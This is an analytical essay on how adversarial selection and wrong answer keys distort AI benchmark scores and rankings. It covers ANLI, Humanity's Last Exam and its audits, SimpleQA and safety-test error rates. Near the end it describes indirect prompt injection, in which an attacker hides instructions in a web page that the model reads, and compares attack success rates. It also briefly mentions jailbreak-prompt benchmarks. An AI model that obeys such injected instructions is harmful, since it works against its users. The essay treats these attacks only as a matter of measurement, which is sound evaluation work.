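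The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of adversary on all four datasets, even excluding cases where a model was tested on a set filtered by its own base model. Strong adversaries greatly distorted the ranking on MNLI and SNLI. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order varied.

Phang and colleagues suggest that noise near the floor could instead explain the unstable order. Filtering with a strong adversary leaves mostly items on which every model is close to guessing. On MNLI and SNLI, all 18 models then scored between about 35 and 45 percent, with an average gap of 0.6 points between neighbors in the ranking, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places.

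The scores on the unfiltered sets fit this explanation. On SNLI, 11 of the 18 models scored between 91.0 and 93.1 percent, while the same 11 ranged from 61.9 to 87.6 percent on Cosmos QA. Small changes in score could therefore reorder these models on SNLI, whereas Cosmos QA had wide gaps that filtering might not erase.

Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full set with its rank on the set filtered by its own base model. All but the weakest models fell, typically by several places, and none rose. Noise can't so easily explain this result, because random shuffling would push the top models down but the bottom ones up, by 8.5 places on average for a model that started last of 18. The absence of any rise is good evidence of a real penalty. The penalty may be small in points, though, since a model on a crowded leaderboard can fall several places by losing one or two points.

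The weakest models, by contrast, did slightly better on three of the datasets as the adversary got stronger. This may be because weak models rely on crude rules of thumb, so filtering with a weak adversary leaves many items on which those rules give the wrong answer. A stronger adversary answers those items correctly, and the filter then removes them. If this explanation is right, a weak adversary's test set is unfair to weak models in general, including models with a different base.

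ANLI provides separate evidence, because people wrote its items to fool a model. Phang and colleagues trained their models only on MNLI and SNLI and tested them on each round of ANLI. On the first round, about half scored at chance, and the stronger ones scored well above chance. On the second and third rounds, most models scored at chance and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa-Large, which was the base model for the adversaries in those two rounds, scored well below chance.

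RoBERTa-Large had the fifth-highest average of the 18 models on the four ordinary datasets, but here it did worse than models that were guessing. Noise near chance accuracy can't explain that result. The tested copy had never seen ANLI's training data, whereas the models the writers were trying to fool had been trained on earlier rounds, so the weaknesses the writers found remained in a model trained on different data.

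Phang and colleagues saw a broadly similar pattern on AdversarialQA, a set of reading questions that people wrote against three different models. But only two of the models that questions in these two benchmarks were written against, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, were among the 18 models, and neither was among the strongest. They therefore drew no firm conclusion about how much writing questions against a model hurts that model's results. Stronger models still did relatively better on both benchmarks overall.

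### Humanity's Last Exam

The models that screened the questions for HLE should carry a penalty there. Phan and colleagues tested four of them alongside four models that they don't list among the screening models. These are the scores on the questions without images:

| Model | Screening model | Reasoning model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | 2.3 |
| Grok 2 | No | No | 3.2 |
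| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | No | 4.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | No | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | Yes | 6.6 |
| o1 | Yes | Yes | 7.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | No | Yes | 8.5 |
| o3-mini | No | Yes | 13.4 |

The four models not used in screening average 7.9 percent, and the four screening models average 4.8. This gap may reflect model type rather than a penalty from screening, since three of the models not used in screening are reasoning models and only one of the screening models is. Among the non-reasoning models, Grok 2, the only one not used in screening, beat GPT-4o and lost to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Among the reasoning models, o1, the only one used in screening, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and trailed DeepSeek R1 by 0.7 points, which is within sampling error.

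The gap between o1 and o3-mini is too large to be sampling error. The screening may have penalized o1, since o3-mini is a smaller model, also from OpenAI, and still scored higher. But the screening covered every subject, so a penalty alone should have put o1 behind in all of them. Instead, o3-mini's lead is concentrated in mathematics, where it scored 18.6 percent to o1's 7.4, and physics, where it scored 15.3 to 6.9. In the humanities, o1 led by 8.8 to 5.2. These scores are consistent with o1 being penalized throughout and making up for it in the humanities with wider knowledge, but also with o3-mini simply being better at mathematics.

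Another screening model, o1-mini, did surprisingly badly. It scored 4.05 percent on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), a leaderboard from April of that year, behind Llama 3.2 90B Vision at 5.53 percent. Llama wasn't used in the screening and isn't a reasoning model, yet Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) notes that reasoning models tended to do better than others.

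An unpaired test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.02. But the pair was picked from a leaderboard of 24 models because it looked odd, and such a pair will often turn up by chance. Two other models from outside the screening, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored slightly below o1-mini.

None of these comparisons includes evidence that the models were equally good to start with. Phan and colleagues compared HLE with older benchmarks using results for GPT-4o, o1-preview, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which were used to screen HLE's questions. Measuring the penalty would also require general-test scores, obtained in the same way, for models that were not used in screening. Without those scores, the penalty on HLE is an inference from how the organizers selected the questions, and its size is unknown.

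Selecting against particular models may also explain GPT-4o's low estimated ability in Sharma and colleagues' analysis of HLE's multiple-choice questions. They estimated it at about −1.8, while the middle 80 percent of their 29 models lay between −1.14 and −0.26. They attributed the low estimate to unstable estimation, probably caused by unusually low or inconsistent results.

GPT-4o was also the only one of the 29 models used to screen the questions. Sharma and colleagues tried o1-mini too, but got no usable answers from it. A model that repeats the wrong choices it made during screening would get an unusually low estimate, so an adversary penalty is a plausible alternative explanation. The evidence for it is weak because it comes from a single model whose estimate has a wide margin of error, and because the screening rule allowed one model to answer a multiple-choice question correctly.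 A fair check would compare GPT-4o with models that match it on general tests.

### Other recent benchmarks

Some developers expect this selection to put their own models at a disadvantage. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) introduces FrontierScience, a set of expert-written questions in physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI discarded some tasks that its internal models got right, so it expects the benchmark to be "somewhat biased against these models relative to others". According to *FrontierScience* (2026), the paper on the benchmark, a preliminary question that a model answered correctly was invalid until its writer changed it. Longer research tasks had to be dropped or heavily revised if a model scored highly on them.

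GPT-5.2 still came first, scoring 77 percent on the 100 olympiad-style questions, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 76. A one-question difference can't show which model is better. If GPT-5.2 resembles the internal models, its true lead on questions of this kind may be larger. But OpenAI ran it at a higher effort setting than the other reasoning models, which may have raised its score. Neither effect can be measured from the published scores.

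The direction of the bias still matters when a company's models win on its own benchmark. Selection might have caused the win if the company chose questions that a competitor's models failed, but not if it chose questions that its own models failed.

Selection can also favor the models involved. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models refuse unethical medical requests in Japanese. Liu, Li and colleagues started with 3,350 harmful questions, had five models answer them, and kept the 1,935 that at least two models refused. Because a refusal counts as a good result, this filter should raise the scores of those five models and their relatives, the reverse of an adversary penalty.

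Liu and colleagues looked for such an advantage by comparing 15 models from the five families used for filtering with three models from other companies. Safety scores run from 1 to 10.

| Group | Models | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 8.81 |
| GPT | 4 | 8.75 |
| Qwen | 4 | 6.27 |
| Outside the filtering families | 3 | 6.17 |
| Gemini | 2 | 5.66 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 5.62 |

Two families scored far above the outsiders, and three scored close to them. A test on the models' averages gave a p-value of 0.30. Liu and colleagues conclude that Claude and GPT scored high because of strong safety training rather than the filter.

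The result doesn't rule out a filtering effect. With only three outsiders, the test could detect only a large difference, and a separate calculation gave a range of 0.03 to 2.11 points for the gap between the groups. The families also differ in how safe they really are, which could hide an advantage for Gemini or create an apparent one for Claude. Claude Sonnet 4, the only model that was both a filter and a test subject, scored lower than Claude Opus 4.1, but this is inconclusive because Opus may be safer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the small number of outsiders and the shared ancestry of the filtering and tested models.

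Language models wrote the benchmark's conversations, so Liu and colleagues also tested whether each model family did better or worse on conversations written by its own members. They adjusted for each model's average score and the average score on each question. Gemini and Qwen models showed no clear difference, but Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on conversations that a Claude model had written.

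This looks more like an adversary penalty, as if a Claude model were especially good at finding arguments that sway other Claude models. Another possible explanation is that the conversations written by Claude were milder than the rest. Claude models score close to the maximum of 10, so they can't lead by much on conversations that most models handle well, and milder conversations would shrink their lead even without an adversary penalty.

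The most direct test is to rebuild the benchmark without the suspected adversary. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) did this for a set of prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. Removing either the Llama or the Gemma family from the models used to build the set barely changed that family's scores and ranks. The adversary penalty therefore isn't inevitable, at least when builders select prompts that work on several models. The same test would take a lot of work for HLE, because contributors would have to write new questions.

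### Remedies

Builders can use adversaries from several developers, as HLE's organizers did. This spreads the penalty over more models, which is better than placing it all on one. But models outside the group still have an advantage, as C's lead on the combined failures of A and B shows. Phang and colleagues suggest running AFLite with a varied group of adversaries, or weighting items by which adversaries selected them. They expect this to reduce the harm to any one model and perhaps make the ranking more stable, but to require much more computation. Either change would still leave too many items whose labels people dispute.

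Scoring each model only on items selected against other models works better than averaging its scores on A's failures and B's failures. A would then get 40 percent on B's failures, B would get 40 percent on A's, and C would get 35 percent on both, which is the right order. Averaging would give A and B 20 percent each and C 35 percent, wrongly putting C first.

This method works only if the makers publish which adversary failed which item, and if the adversaries differ enough in the items they fail. If A and B shared 150 failures instead of 120, each would score only 25 percent on the other's set and fall behind C again. The method can't be used on HLE's exact-answer questions, because every screening model failed all of them.

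Another remedy is to leave the adversaries out of the ranking. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the adversary models to measure how hard a set is. In the example, A's failures do put B ahead of C, by 40 percent to 35. But adversaries are usually among the best models of their time, so leaving them out of a new benchmark's ranking excludes the models that readers care about most. This problem fades as newer models replace the adversaries. HLE's screening models are now far behind the leaders, so a comparison between two leading models of late 2026 involves no screening model.

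OpenAI, Google and Anthropic supplied all of HLE's screening models, and their newer models could still be at a slight disadvantage against other developers' models if weaknesses persist from one generation to the next. This is also an inference. RoBERTa's results on ANLI show that a weakness can survive retraining of the same base model, but GPT-4o and GPT-6 are much less closely related than that.

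The most informative check is to test the models on a random sample of the unfiltered pool as well. If the models rank in the same order on both sets, selection probably hasn't distorted the ranking. The pass rates of A and C on the pool differ by 10 points, so separating them would take a sample of about 180 items by Miller's formula.

Checking a ranking against a random sample takes many more items when the models' scores are close. Separating two models that score 94 and 92 percent, and disagree on 6 percent of the items, would take a sample of almost 1,200 items. A small random sample can therefore reveal a large distortion in the ranking but can't confirm the order of models with nearly equal scores.

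Makers can also combine items that A failed with items that it passed. Suppose C passes 35 percent of A's 200 failures and about 79 percent of a sample of the 800 items that A passed. Weighting these rates by each group's share of the pool gives 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 79, or about 70 percent, which is C's true pass rate. The same calculation gives A 80 percent. If A answers partly at random, makers have to retest it on both groups, because they used its first answers to sort the items.

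This calculation ranks the models correctly and estimates how well they do on the pool. It takes little work when the benchmark was made by filtering a finished pool, because the makers still have the items they removed.

Restoring the rejected attempts works less well for ANLI and HLE, because people wrote those items while seeing the models' answers, and even the attempts that failed to fool a model were written to fool it. It would still reduce the bias, but a neutral comparison needs questions from people who never saw the models' answers.

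## How many of the remaining failures are errors in the answer key

Even a ranking that holds up against a random sample of the pool depends on the answer key. A model can lose a point without making a mistake if the reference answer is wrong or the question has no single right answer. Items with these answer-key errors are usually a small part of a general test, but they can make up much of a failure set.

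### Why failure sets collect bad items

Suppose 30 of the 1,000 items in a pool have an answer-key error. A model that misses 10 percent of the other 970 items gets 97 wrong. If it also loses the point on all 30 items with errors, it has 127 recorded failures, and about 24 percent of them come from the answer key. A better model would miss fewer of the 970 items but still lose those 30 points, so answer-key errors would make up a larger share of its failures.

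| Accuracy on sound items (%) | Sound items missed | Bad items missed | Bad items among the failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 485 | 30 | 6 |
| 80 | 194 | 30 | 13 |
| 90 | 97 | 30 | 24 |
| 98 | 19 | 30 | 61 |

In general, if a share e of the pool is bad and the model's accuracy on sound items is a, the bad share of its failures is

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a)).

Using several adversary models raises the share of bad items, as using a better one does. If two models each answer 90 percent of the sound items correctly and share half their failures, both fail only about 49 sound items. Both also fail the 30 bad items, which then make up 38 percent of the set.

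Keeping only the items that a model misses repeatedly also raises the share with wrong keys. It removes items that the model missed by bad luck, but not those with wrong keys, on which a good model will be marked wrong every time. In the earlier example of repeated attempts, a model had a 95 percent chance on 800 of 1,000 items, an even chance on 150 and no chance on the other 50. Suppose 30 of those 50 have wrong keys. They make up 18 percent of the roughly 165 items that the model misses on a single attempt, and 55 percent of the roughly 55 that it misses five times in a row.

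The formula overstates the share of failures that come from bad items if models sometimes give the same wrong answer as the key. If the 98 percent model does so on a third of the bad items, the share falls from 61 to 51 percent. Human checking also lowers the share, but to get it below 5 percent in the last row of the table, reviewers would have to catch about 97 percent of the bad items without discarding any sound ones.

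Dropping solved items from a finished benchmark carries a milder version of the same risk. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis began scoring models on 40 questions from CritPt v2, a test of research-level physics. It had started with 70 and dropped the 30 that seven leading models each solved in all five attempts. The benchmark's developers had already revised the questions. If two flawed questions remained, dropping the 30 would have raised their share of the test from 3 percent to 5 percent.

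Phang and colleagues found signs of this concentration when they filtered older language datasets. Human annotators agreed less on the labels of the remaining items when the model used for filtering was stronger. Some of these items probably have no single right label, but disagreement doesn't prove that a label is wrong, because annotators also make more mistakes on subtle sentences.

### What re-checking has found in other benchmarks

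In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) re-checked 15 older benchmarks that leading models had nearly solved, taking random samples from many of them. They gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model missed. They removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, and corrected the reference answer where that was the only error.

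In one arithmetic problem from the SVAMP set, 14 bags hold equal numbers of cookies, and the question is how many bags of cookies there are. The answer key lists 2. Vendrow and colleagues sampled 300 SVAMP questions, removed 27 and corrected the answers to three more.

On most of the 15 benchmarks, faulty items caused more than half of the models' failures. On four of them, including SVAMP, the share of faulty items exceeded the error rate developers had reported for leading models, so the models must have matched some of the faulty keys. The method misses an item when every model's answer matches a faulty key, so the true number of errors could be higher.

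Some of the remaining failures, though, reflected real weaknesses in the models rather than errors in the answer key. Several models couldn't work out what "it" refers to in a story about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it got full of ink". When asked for the second of two events, several models gave the first more than 85 percent of the time.

Very hard items are prone to errors because few people can check the answers. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, which the research group Epoch AI maintains. In May 2026, a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that an update the following month addressed errors in 42 percent of them.

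### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

HLE combines extreme difficulty with strict screening by strong models, so it was likely to collect many bad items. After the release, its organizers offered rewards for reports of errors. In April 2025, Scale AI and its partners removed the faulty questions these reports exposed, along with some that a web search could answer. They replaced some of the removed questions and finalized the exam at 2,500 questions.

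A few months later FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientists, estimated that about 29 percent of the biology and chemistry questions had incorrect or misleading answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to compare the answers with published research. The article attributes the errors to the original review, in which experts spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy.

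The exam's makers reported lower figures. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* gives an expert disagreement rate of 15.4 percent for the whole exam and about 18 percent for a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions. If one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, the rate for that subset rises to 25 percent, close to FutureHouse's estimate.

Reviewers make mistakes too, so the estimated error rate depends on how many of them must reject a question before it counts as an error. If three reviewers read a sound question and each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one rejects it but only about a 3 percent chance that a majority does. Flagging every question that even one reviewer rejects therefore exaggerates the error rate, while requiring a majority can miss an error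 that only one specialist notices.

The rate could have reached 15.4 percent even if the contributors were careful. If the screening models together missed a fifth of the sound submissions, and reviewers removed sound and bad questions equally often, an error rate of only 3.5 percent among the submissions would have produced it.

The most thorough audit comes from researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, sorted all 2,500 questions in two stages:

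1. Outside experts judged each question, its reference answer and its worked solution. Several leading models also attempted the question eight times, to reveal cases where they consistently disagreed with the key. Internal reviewers then approved 668 questions without changes.
2. Two independent teams of experts proposed repairs to questions that looked fixable, and models suggested others. Internal experts chose the final version, which produced 1,143 revised questions.

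The remaining 689 questions stayed "uncertain", often because the reviewers lacked the expertise to check them. Zhai and colleagues repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, which is why many of the uncertain ones come from other fields.

One repaired question described a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The original answer key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network running through the brainstem. The nerve's center is in the midbrain, so a model would have lost the point for answering correctly.

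Fewer than 1,143 keys were wrong, because many of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs, averaging five attempts at each. In the table, "faulty items" are those whose question or reference answer they changed.

| Model | All items, original (%) | All items, repaired (%) | Faulty items, original (%) | Faulty items, repaired (%) |
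|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Scores rose by 8 to 12 points overall and by 30 to 40 points on the faulty items. Dividing the first gain by the second gives the share of items that were faulty, because the other questions didn't change. For Gemini 3 Pro, that share is 7.8/29.9, or 26 percent. It is also 26 percent for four other models, and 24 and 29 percent for the remaining two.

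This gives an estimate of how many failures the key caused. Gemini 3 Pro missed 59.6 percent of the original questions. About a third of those failures were on faulty items, but repairing the items raised its score by only 7.8 points, or 13 percent of what it had missed. For the other models, the repairs recovered between 11 and 15 percent of what they had missed. The models still missed about half of the faulty items after the questions and keys were repaired, so a model that failed a faulty item would sometimes have failed it anyway.

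The repaired questions look easier than the rest of the exam, at least for the weaker models. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 43 percent on them and, by subtraction, about 24 percent on the questions that Zhai and colleagues did not repair. Screening the questions against models would produce this pattern, since an easy question could pass only if its key was wrong. The unrepaired questions also include the uncertain ones, some of which probably still have wrong keys.

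Another possible explanation is that the new answer keys favor the models, which helped to find the faulty items and propose new answers. If the experts leaned toward answers on which the models agreed, the new keys would favor models in general and make them look alike. The seven models' scores do fall within 10 points of each other on the repaired items, compared with about 24 points on the rest. Zhai and colleagues say that experts always made the final decision. To settle the matter, experts who never saw a model's answers would have to check a sample of the repairs.

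Several members of the team work on Alibaba's Qwen models. The Qwen model in the table gained 8.2 points overall, less than most of the others, so the repairs don't appear to have favored it.

### The ceiling on scores

A model that answered every question correctly would still lose points on items with wrong keys, so it would score below 100 percent. If the 15.4 percent disagreement rate equals the share of wrong keys on HLE, that model would score about 85 percent.

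The repairs in the Alibaba audit suggest a lower ceiling, probably somewhat above 74 percent. It would be 74 percent if 26 percent of the keys were useless, but some repairs only fixed the notation in a question and left the answer unchanged, and the models matched between 8 and 20 percent of the original keys on faulty items. Errors among the uncertain questions would lower the ceiling.

Claude Mythos 5 scored 59.0 percent without tools, which is 41 points below 100 percent but only about 26 below a ceiling of 85 percent. The table shows how the share of a model's failures that come from questions with wrong answer keys grows as its score rises, assuming that 15.4 percent of the keys are wrong and the model never matches one of them.

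| Score on HLE (%) | Bad items among the failures (%) |
|---|---|
| 8.0 (o1) | 17 |
| 25.3 (GPT-5) | 21 |
| 59.0 (Claude Mythos 5, without tools) | 38 |
| 64.5 (Claude Mythos 5, with tools) | 43 |
| 75 | 62 |

o1's low score on the exam mostly reflected questions it couldn't answer. A leading model of late 2026 is in a different position, so anyone who wants to know what it can't do should first re-check the questions it missed for errors in the answer key. The 85 multiple-choice questions that all 29 models missed in Sharma and colleagues' analysis would be a good place to start.

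Wrong keys also distort measures of confidence. HLE reports a calibration error, which is the gap between a model's stated confidence in its answers and how often they are right. Repairing the faulty items cut GPT-5.2's calibration error on them from 63 to 28. Part of its apparent overconfidence came from high confidence in correct answers that had been marked wrong.

### When a better model loses the point

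Wrong answer keys also affect how well a benchmark separates models. Suppose a fifth of the keys are wrong, and model A answers 90 percent of the correctly keyed items correctly while model B answers 80 percent. If neither model ever matches a wrong key, they score 72 and 64 percent. The order is still right, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, and the items with wrong keys don't help separate the models.

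Now suppose that the wrong keys reflect a common misconception. B shares it and matches 60 percent of them, while A matches only 10 percent. A then scores 74 percent and B scores 76, so the weaker model wins. If e is again the share of bad items, this happens whenever

e × (B's lead in matching wrong keys) > (1 − e) × (A's lead on sound items).

When 15.4 percent of the answer keys are wrong, a 1-point lead on the correctly keyed questions disappears if the weaker model matches the wrong keys about 5.5 points more often. Wrong keys can therefore change the order of models with close scores, though a large lead is fairly safe. A model can match wrong keys because it has seen the public questions with their answers, in which case the benchmark would reward memorization over knowledge.

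Alibaba's results are consistent with this. The bad keys distorted the absolute scores much more than the ranking. On the whole exam, repairing them didn't reverse the order of any two models, though it narrowed Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 from 7.1 points to 4.9. On the faulty items alone, GPT-5.2 ranked third with the original keys, 5.6 points behind Claude Opus 4.6, and first with the repaired ones, 2.3 points ahead. The second gap is within sampling error, since there are only about 560 faulty items.

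That may not hold for models with different strengths, because the errors aren't spread evenly across subjects. Zhai and colleagues found that repairing faulty items raised scores most in physics and in biology and medicine. A model that is unusually good at biology loses more points to errors in the biology answer key than a model that is strongest in mathematics.

### HLE-Diamond

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI also made HLE-Diamond, which replaced the exam in Artificial Analysis' main index. Half of its 1,000 questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes the set as "refined and updated" and lists 272 questions that include an image. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* specifies that models get one attempt per question, without tools, and that a language model grades the answers.

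In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68 percent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60. Opus 5.5 and Astra both scored 78 percent on the reasoning half, so Opus 5.5's lead over Astra came entirely from the knowledge half, where it scored 58 percent and Astra 50. An unpaired test of that 8-point gap gives a p-value of about 0.01.

The lower scores on knowledge questions could mean that the facts are obscure or that more of the answers in the key are wrong. The announcement from Artificial Analysis gives no error rate for either half and doesn't explain how the makers checked the answers, so we don't know what a model would score on the new edition if it answered every question correctly. The reasoning scores show that a model can match the answer key on at least 78 percent of the questions in that half.

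We also can't tell from the scores how much the refinement changed. Fable 5 scored 55.5 percent on the original exam in August and Fable 5.1 scored 60 on HLE-Diamond in October, but these are different models, and choosing 1,000 questions can change the difficulty as well as the error rate. When Artificial Analysis similarly updated AA-Omniscience, its own knowledge test, it revised faulty questions, which should raise scores, but also removed questions that had become too easy, which should lower them. On average, models scored 2 points lower on the new version. Isolating the effect of better keys on HLE would require grading the same answers with both the old and the new keys.

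## Whether a low score can be compared with general tests or with people

Repairing HLE's answer key raised scores by about 10 points, far less than the gap between scores on HLE and on general tests. In early 2025, models that scored around 90 percent on MMLU scored around 5 percent on HLE. This gap may not reflect the difference between ordinary academic knowledge and expert knowledge.

### Humanity's Last Exam next to MMLU

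The opening figure of *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* compares the scores of GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 on HLE with their scores on MMLU, GPQA and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The caption cites the low HLE scores as evidence that the exam measures advanced academic ability effectively. But all four models were used to screen the exam's questions, and they would have scored low on any questions they had already failed, however elementary.

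The mix of subjects explains little of the gap. Mathematics makes up 41 percent of HLE, a far larger share than in MMLU, but reweighting the subjects could not raise GPT-4o's HLE score above 6.4 percent, its score in its best subject, biology and medicine. The limit for o1 is 10.4 percent.

Guessing explains little of the gap between MMLU and HLE scores either. A model that scores 90 percent on MMLU gains only about 3 points from guessing, because it guesses on few questions. A model that knew nothing would score 25 percent on MMLU, where each question has four options, and at most 4.8 percent on HLE. Answer options can also help a model check its reasoning, and models did better on HLE's multiple-choice questions than on its exact-answer ones. But the multiple-choice questions also passed a looser screening, so the difference doesn't show how much the format helps.

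The test conditions differed too. Phan and colleagues ran HLE themselves but took the older benchmarks' scores from the companies' own reports. Google showed Gemini five worked examples before each MMLU question, while OpenAI and Anthropic showed their models none. This probably changed the scores by a few points at most.

A low score on HLE may reflect how the questions were selected as well as how difficult they are. Many require graduate-level knowledge, but the instructions let reviewers accept easier questions that the models had failed, as well as a handful of riddles and questions about films. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that questions which stump models "could simply be adversarial to models without testing advanced knowledge", and they added two rounds of human review to keep such questions out.

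The published counts allow only a very rough estimate of how much selection lowered the models' scores. About 57,000 of the 70,000 logged attempts did not get past the screening. If at least one of six models answered each of these correctly, the models' average score on all attempts was between about 14 percent (exactly one correct each time) and 81 percent (all six correct each time). The four screening models in the figure average 4.9 percent on the finished exam, so on this assumption selection lowered their scores by somewhere between 9 and 76 points.

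GPT-5, which had no part in the screening, still missed three-quarters of the questions, so real difficulty probably accounts for much of the gap. The figure would support that conclusion better if it included models from outside the screening.

### SimpleQA scores read as rates of false answers

GPT-4o answered 38.2 percent of SimpleQA's questions correctly, but annotators had written those questions against GPT-4 models. A reader who doesn't know this might conclude that most of what GPT-4o says is false. OpenAI used SimpleQA to calculate a "hallucination rate" in a report on how GPT-5 handles sensitive conversations. It described the benchmark as a diverse set of fact-seeking questions and didn't mention that they were written against GPT-4 models.

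A low score isn't even a high rate of false answers on SimpleQA itself, because models can decline to answer. Wei and colleagues report the two outcomes separately:

| Model | Correct (%) | Incorrect (%) | Not attempted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 |

Claude 3 Haiku has by far the lowest score and also the fewest false answers. GPT-4o knows much more but almost never declines.

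A question was included in SimpleQA only if one of the OpenAI models answered it wrongly, and declining to answer didn't count, so selection directly affected the "incorrect" column. Wei and colleagues tested Claude models to check that the questions weren't hard only for GPT-4o. The Claude models also scored low, and Wei and colleagues concluded that SimpleQA is probably hard for leading models in general. This is good evidence against a large adversary penalty, but it doesn't show that the questions are typical of what people ask.

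OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart based on real conversations, shows a much lower error rate for GPT-4o. About 12.9 percent of the model's factual claims were incorrect, and 20.6 percent of its responses contained at least one major error. Selection may help explain the difference from 60.8 percent, but there are other possible reasons. The model could search the web in those conversations, and the 12.9 percent figure counts individual claims within longer answers. Wei and colleagues leave open whether accuracy on short questions predicts accuracy in long answers.

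The word "hallucination" is another source of confusion. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use it only for output that conflicts with a model's training data or with the text the model was given. If a model whose training data ends in 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host, its answer is out of date but isn't a hallucination in this sense, because it matches the training data. The paper classifies SimpleQA as a test of factuality, which checks answers against facts about the world.

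### Error rates on difficult prompts

OpenAI has been more careful with its safety tests. In the system card for GPT-5, it said that recent models were nearly perfect on its standard set of requests for forbidden content, so it had added a harder set, the Production Benchmarks. It described these conversations as "representative of production data". In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI instead describes them as representative of "challenging examples" from that data. It now says that it built the tests around cases its models were handling badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

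OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows how far apart the two kinds of rate can be. Besides running the difficult prompts, OpenAI took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply in each, and used an automatic grader to find violations. These are the results for sexual content:

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies to difficult prompts (%) | 5.6 | 5.2 |
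| Violations in simulated ordinary traffic (%) | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Sol's rate is 74 times higher on the difficult prompts than in the simulation. Most of that difference could come from the denominator, because the simulation counts every conversation, including those about recipes and spreadsheets. If about 1.3 percent of conversations resembled the difficult prompts and the rest never led to a violation, the denominator would explain the whole difference.

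The models also rank differently, with Sol slightly better than GPT-5.5 on the difficult prompts but worse in the simulation, where violations rose by 40 percent. The evidence for a reversal is weak because Sol's 0.4-point lead on the difficult prompts may be noise, and OpenAI tested several categories at a lenient significance level without correcting for the number of categories. Still, a company that looked only at the difficult prompts would have seen no sign of the increase in violations.

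OpenAI gives a similar warning about its test of factual errors, which uses conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged as containing a mistake. It expects error rates there to be much higher than in ordinary use. Astra made far fewer errors than Sol on this test, but the flagged conversations were with earlier models. If Sol was one of them, some of the conversations are in the test because Sol got them wrong, and the gap between the two models partly reflects an adversary penalty.

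Outsiders can't always check how a company chose its test items. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complain that the Astra card gives "barely any details" about an internal hallucination benchmark, not even the number of items.

Which failure rate matters depends on the harm. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger Zvi welcomed the shift toward ordinary traffic and wrote that he cares little whether a determined user can extract hateful statements, as long as they are rare in practice. Rare failures matter far more when a single one could help someone carry out a serious attack.

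### Attack success rates

Researchers who test a model's defenses usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that get the model to do something it shouldn't. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that these rates often don't support conclusions about which system is safer or which attack works better, because many comparisons are between unlike things and some measurements don't capture what they are supposed to.

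The Astra card contains two such rates for the same model, both for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. On OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attacks, up from 96.23 percent for its predecessor. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks chosen from its public competitions and recorded whether any of 15 attempts succeeded.

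| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test, per attempt (%) | 3.77 | 0.21 |
| Gray Swan's test, within 15 attempts (%) | 27.0 | 8.5 |

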